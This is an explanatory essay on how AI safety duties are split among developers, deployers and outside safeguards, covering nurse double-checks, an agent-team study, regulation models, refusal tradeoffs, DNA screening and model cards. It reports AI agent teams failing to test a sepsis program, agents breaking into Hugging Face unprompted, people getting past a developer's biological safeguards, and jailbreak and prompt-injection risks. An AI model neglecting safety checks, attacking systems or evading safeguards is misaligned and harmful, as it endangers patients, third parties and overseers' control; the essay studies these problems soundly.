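Children's hospitals around the world have had two nurses check medicines for decades, which provides some evidence of what a second checker adds. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. That is a reduction of 29 per cent, and the researchers who measured it doubted that it mattered clinically. If the second nurse had independently caught nine in ten of the first one's errors, the reduction would have been 90 per cent.

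Later work has not settled whether double-checking reduces medication errors. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, ten observational and three randomised. They rated three of the 13 as good quality. One of those linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses complied with double-checking. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

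The most informative study is *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2021). Observers on nine wards of a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. They distinguished independent checks from "primed" ones, in which one nurse shares information that may influence the other, such as by asking "That's five millilitres, isn't it?" instead of letting a colleague work out the dose independently. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026), a review of this research, reports that the nurses carried out more than 90 per cent of the double checks expected of them, but only about 1 per cent of the checks were fully independent. Primed checks did not significantly reduce errors.

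These nurses did carry out the second check, so this is not simply free riding. The check added little because it started from the first nurse's answer, which makes this a common-cause failure. People may also take this shortcut because a colleague has already looked, and the study cannot separate the two explanations. One result suggests that motive matters. When hospital rules did not require a second check and nurses did one anyway, errors were rarer and less serious, according to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2020). Perhaps nurses who ask for a second opinion want to know the answer, but they may also be more careful in everything else.

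However, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of past errors in public and private hospitals, found that double-checked medicines had lower odds of a harmful error. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* reports that a hospital that switched to single-checking recorded four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months a year earlier, but such small numbers can't show that the switch was safe. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices accepted that good studies are scarce but still defended the judicious use of double checks. That seems fair, since hardly anyone has measured truly independent checks on a ward. If the toymaker tests the fox by rerunning the developer's own questions, its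 test will be like a primed check and will mostly confirm what the developer already believed.

### Nine agents and a sepsis detector

Psychologists use the term *diffusion of responsibility* for people's tendency to act less when others present could also act. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar among AI agents. They gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine copies of the same model, and compared how safe the results were. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually about 30 times for each model and arrangement.

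In one task the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They worked from the records of 400 patients, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, of whom 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both, because catching 95 per cent of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average to at least $1,445. The agents had to decide which goal to put first.

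In the team, a project manager split the work into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message each other. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, whether any had noticed that it missed patients, and whether any had tried to fix this. Teams of Mythos Preview did all three less often than the single agent, even though any of a team's nine agents could have run the test. Across all five models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team's. Among runs that were alike in testing,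 noticing and fixing, the difference was only about 4 points. The researchers caution that this does not prove cause and effect, because they assigned agents to teams at random but only observed which ones tested.

Most of the obvious remedies failed to close the gap on this task:

- Reviewers who had to approve each module did not close it, even when their instructions told them to consider the safety of the whole system.
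- Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the system's safety and should fix any problem it saw.
- A rule that coders must report safety concerns to the project manager, who would then decide what to do, failed as well.
- A group chat helped the two most capable models somewhat.

The teams did best when one coder served as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and the power to change any file, and the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work. The two measures together brought the teams back to the single agent's level on all the models. The lead alone worked on only some models. The specification alone helped modestly and apparently worked differently, making agents more cautious within their own modules rather than prompting them to test the whole system.

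These results fit the volunteer's dilemma in one respect, since making everyone responsible left each agent with eight others who might act, whereas naming one agent removed the doubt about who should act. But the remedies also differed in other ways. The safety lead could edit the code, while the project manager could only read it and depended on the coders to report problems. So authority and first-hand knowledge may matter as much as being named. The fox's supply chain has no equivalent of the safety lead, since none of the companies can rewrite another's work.

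The agents' reasons also differ from a company's. They had no bills to pay or profits to protect, so they were not free riding in Varian's sense. They mostly kept to their assigned tasks, much as the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed treated harm as outside their module. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that this can be sensible, because an agent that goes beyond its instructions can also do damage.

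The explanation fits another task less well. In that task, agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to balance attracting readers against limiting misinformation. Teams again did worse, by 12 to 17 points for four of the models and by 3 points for Mythos Preview. But testing, noticing and fixing accounted for only about 16 per cent of the overall gap, and that share was not statistically significant. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap even though none of its ordinary teams noticed the misinformation in any run. Adding a safety lead and a specification still helped, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6.

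In the same study, teams of eleven or twelve agents wrote consulting proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients. Opus 4.1 teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but teams with an independent ethics lead wrote more ethical ones than the single agent. All the models in the study come from one developer, so other companies' agents may divide responsibility differently. Still, a good result for one agent is weak evidence that a team of the same agents will behave well.

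### A developer that leaves the work to its customer

Unlike these agents, companies have profits to protect. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a developer of a general-purpose model and a deployer that adapts it to a specialised use. They examined what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety, or "floor", for one company or both.

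In the game, the regulator first announces the floors, and the two companies then agree how to split the revenue. Next, the developer brings the technology to some level of safety, and the deployer can raise it further. Revenue equals the final level of safety, because customers in the model pay more for a safer product. Each company's cost is the square of its own contribution, so doubling a contribution quadruples its cost. If either company walks away, both get nothing.

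Suppose the developer and the deployer split revenue equally. Each unit of safety that the deployer adds earns it half a unit. Its cost is the square of what it adds, so a small further addition costs, per unit, twice the amount already added. The deployer therefore stops at 0.25, where the cost per unit reaches the half unit it earns. The developer faces the same calculation and also adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each company receives half of that, which leaves 0.1875 after its cost of 0.0625.

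Now the regulator requires the deployer alone to sell a product with safety of at least 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 the companies already reach. The developer can then invest nothing, knowing that the deployer must make up the whole 0.49. The developer's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, which is half of 0.49 at no cost. The deployer pays 0.2401 to earn 0.245 and keeps 0.0049, barely enough to stay in business. Safety falls to 0.49. Without the floor, investing nothing would have lowered the developer's payoff to 0.125, because the deployer would have added only its usual 0.25.

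A fall of 0.01 is small, but other floors reduce safety more. With an equal split, the developer gains by investing nothing whenever the floor on the deployer lies between 0.375 and 0.5. A floor just above 0.375 would cut safety by almost a quarter. If the floor is below 0.375, the developer ignores it. If it is above 0.5, safety rises, but the developer contributes just enough to keep the deployer from quitting, and the deployer's profit is zero.

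The equal split affects this result. In their proof, Laufer and colleagues let the companies renegotiate the split once they know the floor, and choose the one that gives the highest combined profit. The developer then takes almost 88 per cent of the revenue and invests 0.245, nearly as much as before. Safety still falls to 0.49, and the deployer ends up with nothing. So a weak floor can backfire even if the developer keeps investing in safety. They proved that for any split in which both companies get some revenue, some weak floor on the deployer will backfire. They also found the effect in simulations where the companies invest in performance as well as safety.

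| Rule | Developer invests | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floors | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the deployer, equal split | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the deployer, new split | 0.245 | 0.49 | 0.370 | 0 |
| Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the deployer, equal split | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Setting a minimum safety level for each company can help everyone. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the deployer must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's payoff rises to 0.25. Without the rule, each company did too little safety work because it paid the full cost of that work but received only half of what the work earned. A single firm that owned both businesses would have chosen a safety level of 1 without a regulator.

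The developer and deployer could not have reached this outcome by promising each other to invest more. Once the developer had put in its 0.5, the deployer could raise its own payoff from 0.25 to 0.3125 by adding only 0.25 instead of the agreed 0.5. The developer would then be left with 0.125, less than if it had never made the agreement. The floors make the promise enforceable. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some firms openly call for regulation.

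### When the developer's fee depends on its work

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reached a different conclusion about weak floors. In the paper's model, one developer sells access to several deployers, who compete for the same customers. Accidents such as toxic replies or unqualified advice cost the deployers money. The developer and the deployers can both make accidents rarer by collecting more data for safety training, though each addition helps less than the one before. Data that the deployers collect helps more because it suits the product better.

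Each deployer has a target amount of safety training, beyond which more data would cost more than the accidents it would prevent. The deployer supplies whatever part of that target the developer hasn't. Suppose the target is 100 units. If the developer's work is worth 40 units to the deployer, the deployer adds 60. If the developer raises its contribution to 70, the deployer adds only 30. The total stays at 100 until the developer alone provides more than that. Deployers do less when the developer does more, as a free rider would, but this never makes the product less safe.

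A floor on the deployers below 100 therefore changes nothing, because they would reach 100 anyway. A weak floor on the developer does not backfire either, but it may only move work from the deployers to the developer without making the product safer. Strict floors raise safety but reduce profits, and Tsoy warns that deployers might then give up AI or the developer might leave the market.

The developer may still invest too little in safety. Its work benefits every deployer, but it negotiates a separate fee with each and recovers only part of what the work is worth to them. The deployers would gain as a group by paying for more, but they can't do this while negotiating separately. Each deployer, however, invests more in its own safety work than would be best for the industry's combined profits, because lower accident costs help it win customers from its rivals. Tsoy also found that dividing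 an existing liability between developer and deployers would change neither safety nor profits, because the developer would recover its share through higher fees. This holds only if companies can bargain freely, and a small toymaker usually pays a published price.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement over weak floors to the earlier model's simple quadratic costs and its treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain seems especially important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix the developer's share of revenue before either does any work, so the developer loses nothing by leaving work to a deployer that the law requires to finish it. In Tsoy's model, the companies negotiate fees after the developer has invested. A developer that has done little leaves the deployers with higher costs, so they will pay it less.

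Suppose the companies in the example with the floor of 0.49 instead agree a lump-sum fee after the developer's work is done. Costs and revenue stay the same, and the fee gives the developer half of what the deployer will have left after its own costs. A developer that invested nothing would now earn 0.125, and one that invested 0.25 would earn 0.1875. The developer would therefore choose to invest, and the weak floor would do no harm.

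The effect of a floor also depends on the shape of the deployer's costs. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the deployer adds 0.25 however little the developer has done, so without a floor the developer has reason to fear the result of its own neglect. In Tsoy's model, deployers make up the shortfall for their own sake, so the developer can already rely on them and a weak floor gives it no new assurance.

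Neither paper tests these assumptions on real companies, so they cannot show how often weak rules backfire. They do suggest that before placing a duty only on deployers, a regulator should find out whether the developer would lose income if it did less. If the developer's fees stay the same whatever it contributes, the danger that Laufer and colleagues describe is real.

Both models also assume that each company can see how safe the other's work is, and that customers reward safety or fines punish the lack of it. A toymaker that cannot inspect the developer's training does not know how much safety work is left to do. Parents who cannot tell a safe toy fox from a dangerous one will not pay more for the safe one. Both models leave out app stores, parents and people who try to misuse the product.

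The most serious omission is catastrophic risk. Tsoy explicitly excludes it and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. Laufer and colleagues represent every kind of harm with a single number that also determines revenue. A catastrophe fits neither description, because it may come without a series of smaller accidents to learn from, and most of the loss may fall on people who never bought the product.

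The harm may also be far more than the company could pay for. Suppose a company worth $50 million could cause a disaster that costs $5 billion, and a $10 million safeguard would lower the chance of it from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The safeguard would save society $50 million on average, but it would save the company at most $500,000, because the company cannot lose more than it is worth. Such a company would not buy the safeguard even if it knew that nobody else would supply it.

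## Whether the model or its surroundings should stop misuse

Neither Laufer and colleagues nor Tsoy considered users who set out to do harm. Stopping such users requires recognising what they are doing. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argued that the AI model usually cannot recognise this, so the main defences against misuse must lie outside it.

### An email like any other

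Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster emails someone to get them to open a harmful attachment or web page. The email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link, but a real colleague could send the same words. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the fraudster doesn't have to show to the model. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to have it refuse to write any emails.

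The general argument is that whether most outputs cause harm depends on how people use them. The model has no access to that information, and a user with bad intentions can hide it. However well it is trained, the model therefore can't judge every request correctly, and it will help some wrongdoers and refuse some innocent requests. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor wanted defences at the places where attackers use a model's outputs. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

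Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers might be able to fix jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to break its developer's rules. But that would not stop a fraudster who asks for a polite email about a deadline, because the model would write it without a jailbreak.

They applied the same reasoning to disinformation and biology. Even if a model never wrote anything false, a propagandist could put its summaries of true news stories in a misleading context. They argued that dangerous biological information is already online, and that the harder tasks for a would-be bioterrorist, such as obtaining materials and growing cells, raise questions that ordinary biologists also ask.

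They granted a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are wrong however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them. They also counted reproducing memorised copyrighted text as a harm in the output itself. Their argument is mainly about misuse. They thought it applied less strongly to accidents and bias, and they set aside cases in which people rely on a flawed model for medical advice. The toy fox's answer about the pink sweets is such a case, so the fox's developer can't use their essay as a reason not to improve the model.

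Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that people believe safety is a property of the model because it would be convenient if true. Developers could establish that a model was safe before releasing it, and courts would know whom to blame if it wasn't. The opposite belief, that safety depends on the model's surroundings, is also convenient, since a developer could use it to leave misuse to email providers and the police. But Narayanan and Kapoor argued that developers had a moral duty to bear some of the costs of misuse because they profit from good uses. They also proposed requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse.

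### When a blanket refusal is worth it

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some of their points were important and others incorrect. He argued that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or setting around it. He added that finding the best place takes skill and careful thought, and that blanket statements excluding either one are unhelpful.

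A footnote in the essay he was answering partly supports him. Narayanan and Kapoor had first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception. A reader pointed out that a model has no way to determine whether the person shown has consented, so it can avoid making such images only by refusing all intimate images. They agreed, and added that many developers refuse them all and that this is a worthwhile tradeoff, whereas refusing all emails would be hard to justify. So a model can prevent misuse without detecting it by refusing a whole category of requests, provided that honest users lose little as a result.

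The dispute is then largely about costs. Let *p* be the share of requests in a category that come from people with bad intentions, and *H* the average harm from answering one of them if nobody else intervenes. Let *d* be the share of that harm that others prevent, and *B* the value of an answer to an honest user. Refusing the whole category is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* × (1 − *d*) > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

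Suppose one email request in 10,000 comes from a fraudster who would steal £2,000, and an honest email is worth £1 to its writer. Refusing 10,000 requests would prevent at most £2,000 of fraud and cost honest users about £10,000, so the model should write the emails. Now suppose one advanced virology question in 10,000 comes from someone with bad intentions, answering that person carries a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing £10 billion, and an answer is worth £100 to an honest scientist. Refusing 10,000 questions would prevent £10 million of expected harm and cost scientists about £1 million.

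These figures are invented, but they show how the right decision depends on other people's safeguards. If others would stop 95 per cent of the attacks, the expected harm falls to £500,000 and the model should answer. If they would stop only half, it is £5 million and the model should refuse. The tipping point is 90 per cent. A developer that answers such questions because it expects somebody else to stop an attack needs some idea of that percentage. (It also matters whether the user could get the same answer elsewhere, which is the question of marginal risk.)

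### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a similar division between two professional communities. *Downstream safety* is the older practice, in which safety engineers assess a product in the setting where people will use it. *Upstream safety* is AI developers' work on what a general-purpose model can do in any setting, such as helping to make a weapon or evading human control.

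Downstream engineers look for hazards and trace their causes. A humanoid robot in a care home needs a limit on its force because it touches frail people. In a factory, the most important control on the same robot may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy. Engineers have tried to assess components without knowing how they will be used, but one of the three researchers found this difficult when advising on an electric motor for cars. A car might have one motor per wheel or a single one on the rear axle, and analysing every possible arrangement was harder than analysing a real design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

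Jailbreaks succeeded in tens of per cent of attempts in some developers' tests, whereas downstream engineers may aim for fewer than one unsafe failure in a million operations. McDermid and colleagues observe that this success rate looks very far from acceptable, but that whether it is acceptable depends on how people use the model.

The case for upstream work is that some risks are not specific to any one product. A maritime regulator can judge an AI system that plans ships' voyages, but it lacks the legal power and staff to assess whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon. McDermid and colleagues would leave such risks to national AI regulators, who would also advise specialist regulators. The national regulators would also handle a fault that hit the booking systems of every form of transport at once.

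They also want developers to share what they learn about how models fail. A developer may know, for example, that its model performs worse when conditions differ from its training data. The maker of a self-driving car can then ask specifically whether road signs in France and Germany differ enough to cause an unsafe manoeuvre, a hazard that neither party could have found as easily alone.

For misuse, though, the relevant context may lie outside the product. An email provider has no contract with the developer whose model wrote a phishing message, and may not know which model wrote it. The developer cannot require the provider to do anything and can rely only on the safeguards it already has.

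### What a model and its operator can see now

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in early 2024, and models and the companies that run them can now see much more. Many models work as agents with access to files, browsers and email accounts. An agent that builds the fraudulent web page, writes the email and sends it can see the malicious content. But the user still decides what the agent sees, and a fraudster can ask for the email alone or describe the page falsely. The premise therefore holds only for what a careful wrongdoer hides from the model. Hiding it means the fraudster must do more of the work without the agent.

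Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in 2024 that the company running a model can have information that the model lacks. An account may have made hundreds of requests, which together reveal more than any single one. Analysts can also take their time or start from an attack that has already happened. The risk of prosecution may deter some users as well. They said developers had not yet published enough to show how well these defenses worked.

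A more recent case shows that knowing who users are is useful but may not reveal their intent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), Anthropic reported in September 2026 that individuals had got around its biological safeguards, including measures to keep out users from certain regions. Anthropic learned that they were "working scientists" only after they had got past the safeguards, and it did not assert that they had meant any harm.

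Some developers now check who users are before giving them sensitive help. OpenAI does this in its programme for trusted defenders, which Hugging Face joined after the July attack. In the calculation about virology questions, if nine in ten honest scientists can verify themselves and get an answer, refusing everybody else costs £100,000 instead of £1 million. Refusal is then worthwhile unless other safeguards would stop 99 per cent of attacks. A verified scientist may still have bad intentions, and the checks only work on a model that somebody hosts. Where they are possible, though, they undermine the claim that a model must either refuse all bioengineering questions or help anyone who asks.

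Active Site, a research group, has also tested the claim that the hard parts of biology are beyond a model's reach. It recruited 153 novices for eight weeks of laboratory work and randomly gave some of them access to language models from mid-2025. The models did not substantially help with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus from scratch, but participants with access did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), whose authors work for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that helped pay for the trial, predicts that this will probably be the last such trial to find so little effect. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the result is only weak reassurance about current ones.

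Agents can also do harm that no user asked for, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had hidden a criminal purpose from them, so missing context does not explain the failure. Their surroundings still mattered, because ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make the same models far less prone to launch attacks.

### Who has to screen DNA orders

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion depends on the outside defence existing. Biology is a good test because AI developers and people who doubt the value of safeguards in models can both point to the same defence, which is screening by companies that make synthetic DNA. Scientists often order DNA from these companies, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and find out who the customer is. A general question about cell culture doesn't show a chatbot what the user will make or, in most cases, who the user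 is.

IFP reports that researchers assessed more than 200 other points at which someone might interrupt a biological attack and found none as promising as nucleic acid synthesis screening. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking American legislators to make this screening compulsory, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), published by FAI, which helped organise the letter.

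In the United States, a new federal policy dated 5 November 2026 puts the main duty on buyers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A buyer that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

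The policy will not be fully in force until October 2027, and it does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. A supplier that sells only to these customers can still choose not to screen. A future administration could revise the policy, and NIST's part in it depends on funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), citing an article in *Science*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that the money would arrive. The Congressional Research Service says the duties fall on suppliers and their customers and "not necessarily" on AI developers.

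Bills in both houses of Congress would go further. One, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers to screen, and would have that screening tested to see whether it works, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

Britain's science and technology department, DSIT, advises buyers and sellers in its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. IFP reported in June 2026 that the government had made compulsory screening a priority but that no requirement was in force. IFP cites an estimate that British society would gain £3.50 for every £1 spent on compulsory screening.

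In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act, which would mostly loosen regulation but includes rules on DNA screening. Health ministers first debated it in June 2026, as Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reported. That day they agreed a position only on a companion directive about modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs.

Melissa Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules to encourage screening in other countries, because suppliers there want access to the American market. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

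### How much partial screening achieves

About 200 companies worldwide sell DNA long enough to make up a gene. IFP puts a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and 11 per cent in the EU. A group of leading suppliers has screened voluntarily for more than a decade, but IFP concludes that screening across the industry is too weak to stop or catch a determined attacker. That conclusion is based partly on unpublished tests, which outsiders cannot check, and on a 2025 study whose methods were strongly disputed. Under the previous American framework, from 2024, suppliers only had to declare that they screened. Later tests found that some suppliers that had made this declaration screened badly, so an AI developer relying on the declarations would have been wrong about those suppliers.

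DNA suppliers' reasons for skipping screening resemble those in Varian's work on free riding. Each supplier pays for its own screening, while nearly all the benefit goes to other people. No one is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, and without good records investigators would struggle to trace a misused sequence to its maker. A human check on a customer costs about $14, although one study brought that down to $1.18 with AI. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so $14 is a noticeable expense for a company whose competitors skip the check.

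IFP argues that screening DNA orders can deter attackers even though they need only one careless supplier, because an attacker who cannot tell which suppliers screen risks an investigation with every order. It compares this to hidden radio transmitters in cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, because thieves did not know which cars to avoid. In IFP's own model, however, screening has almost no benefit when few suppliers do it. The benefit rises quickly once more than 50 or 60 per cent of suppliers screen, and IFP's target is more than 80 per cent by 2030.

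A simple calculation shows why reporting matters as much as refusal. Suppose an attacker chooses suppliers at random, those that screen catch 90 per cent of dangerous orders, half of all refusals lead to an arrest, and an attacker who remains free tries again. If a fifth of suppliers screen, the attacker eventually succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If four-fifths screen, that falls to 44 per cent. If refusals never led to arrests, a persistent attacker would eventually succeed in both cases. The calculation understates the benefit because it leaves out people who never try for fear of being caught. Still, stopping 56 per cent of attackers is well short of the 90 per cent that would have justified answering every virology question in the earlier example.

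IFP opposes a public list of suppliers that screen, because it would reveal which ones do not. But an AI developer needs evidence of how widely suppliers screen before it can reasonably do less to prevent misuse itself. Confidential tests could supply that evidence if the testers shared overall results without naming companies. NIST is due to test suppliers under the new policy, and its results would at least replace the suppliers' own declarations.

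The outside defence may also weaken just as models become more dangerous. Monrad and colleagues (2026), who fund screening, accept in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that advances in AI and laboratory methods mean screening needs improvement and is not enough on its own. They are starting work on other checkpoints, including contract laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens. If the same AI progress makes a model more useful to an attacker and screening less reliable, the two safeguards do not fail independently. This gives developers a reason to keep their own biological safeguards while they campaign for safeguards elsewhere. OpenAI has done so, and offers up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a general way around ChatGPT's biological safeguards.

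Developers can also improve the outside defence. Google DeepMind has built a prototype, SynthID Bio, that puts a hidden mark in proteins designed by AI, and NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents it as a way to give DNA suppliers more confidence in what they ship. Sentinel Bio is supporting work on a shared credential that would let scientists prove their legitimacy once and then use both AI services and DNA suppliers. The credential would give each party information it now lacks, and could reveal suspicious behaviour that no single company would notice. But someone who obtained it by fraud would pass the identity checks at both kinds of provider.

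## What model cards and usage policies pass to deployers

An AI developer can set conditions for its own customers, though not for a DNA supplier or an email provider. It does so mainly in two documents. A *model card* is the developer's published account of a model's intended uses, tests, limits and safeguards. Some developers call theirs a *system card*, especially if it also covers the software around the model. A *usage policy* sets rules for what customers and users may do with a model. A toymaker that reads both should learn what the developer has already done about dangerous answers and what it expects the toymaker to do.

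### A warning label for models

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card because people who wanted to use a trained model had no way to learn about its systematic errors before deploying it. Those errors were discovered only when they harmed someone. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women.

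The proposed card was one or two pages long and centred on test results for separate groups of people and for combinations of groups, because an average can be high even when the model fails one group. A speech program might get 95 per cent of words right across all speakers but only 70 per cent right for five-year-olds, and the toy fox's maker needs the second figure.

The card also listed the developer's intended uses and the uses that were out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea for the out-of-scope list from warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples was "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one). This is a good warning because the developer can find the limit by testing and the customer can easily tell whether a text is too short.

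The two sample cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* described models with one task each, detecting smiles in photographs and toxic comments in text. A developer can test a smile detector on most kinds of faces it will be used on. Nobody can list everything that customers will build on a general-purpose language model, so its developer has to concentrate on risks that many products share. Staufer, Feng and colleagues found in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google focus their system cards on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse. The subjects in OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on websites, include jailbreaks, invented facts, fairness and hacking. Few customers could run such tests themselves, but a toymaker using the model would still have to find out how it answers a five-year-old with a sore stomach.

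Model cards on Hugging Face have often contained more caveats than results. *What's documented in AI* (2024) analysed 32,000 of them. Among the top 100 cards, about 89 per cent of completed limitations sections contained disclaimers, but only 27 per cent of completed evaluation sections contained performance results. The comparison is rough because the figures describe different parts of the cards and are nearly three years old. Even a good card doesn't help a customer who ignores it, and most of the software builders Gao and colleagues interviewed did not mention reading about the model before they started.

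### Informing, assigning and disclaiming

A developer can use a model card or usage policy to inform a deployer of a risk, assign it a task or disclaim responsibility for the result. Suppose the developer of the fox's model reports that the model gave unsafe answers to 4 per cent of medical questions from children under seven. The toymaker now knows something it could not easily have found out itself, though it may not act on it. If the developer instead requires customers to block medical advice in children's products, the toymaker has a task but does not know how often the model fails or what kind of filter would help. If the developer disclaims liability for medical answers, the disclaimer does not make the fox any safer and matters mainly in deciding who should pay for harm.

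The developer can reasonably leave medical questions to the toymaker only if it has described the risk, assigned the task and seen some sign that the toymaker can handle it. A disclaimer doesn't help meet these conditions, but it can be useful if it stops a customer from counting on protection that doesn't exist.

*Building Trust* (2024) proposes that model cards have a "scope" field for known problems that the producer cannot fix or does not intend to. One sample entry is "This is an LLM with no protections; prompt injections are out of scope." (An LLM is a large language model, and a prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in text the model will read.) A deployer that reads this knows it must add its own defences. But the field would mix problems that nobody can fix with problems that the producer could fix but prefers to leave. It is also meant to show people who find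 hazards which ones the producer has ruled out, so they might report less to the producer about the harm those hazards cause.

OpenAI's usage policy on children mainly assigns tasks to deployers. In 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, asked OpenAI about companies that use its models in children's products. OpenAI pointed to rules that require customers to "keep minors safe" and forbid them to expose minors to age-inappropriate content (Murray, Cross and colleagues, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, 2025). OpenAI also expects companies that target children to obey child privacy law and obtain parents' consent, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

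OpenAI gives customers some tools for detecting harmful content, but PIRG could not establish whether customers had to use them. This matters for enforcement because a developer could check automatically whether a customer's software uses a particular filter, but has to look at the product to check whether the customer keeps minors safe.

### Relying on the model's test results

Deployers can make the opposite assumption, that a product is safe because its model is. The fox's maker might read a model card with good results and skip its own tests. But those results describe the model, and the fox adds speech software and a playful character, and its users are small children. Such additions can make a model much safer, as ChatGPT's standard instructions and software did in OpenAI's tests, but they can also make it more dangerous.

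Companies that sell AI agents publish little about the safety of the agents themselves. Staufer and colleagues reviewed public information on 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025 and found no internal safety results for 25 and no information about third-party testing for 23. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 agents had frontier levels of autonomy, and companies had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train their own models, and no company that built its agent on another company's model had published an equivalent evaluation.

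In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer said that many companies "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model. He argued that safety-critical behaviour also comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies, which testing the model alone does not cover.

HubSpot's Breeze, one of the agents in the index, shows how a safety task can pass through three companies. Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models, and businesses use its templates to build agents that work with their customer records. HubSpot has security certifications and has had an outside firm try to break into the system, but it has not published the test's methods or results. Each business decides what its agent may do and is responsible for safeguards specific to that agent. By default a person must approve the agent's actions, though an agent that starts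 automatically can run without approval.

Staufer and colleagues call this "safety delegation". HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the model. They conclude that regulators and buyers who read only the model's documents may be falsely reassured, and that no single entity in such a chain is clearly responsible. They relied on public documents, so private contracts may divide responsibility more clearly than outsiders can see. But a contract between HubSpot and the business would not let either inspect OpenAI's training.

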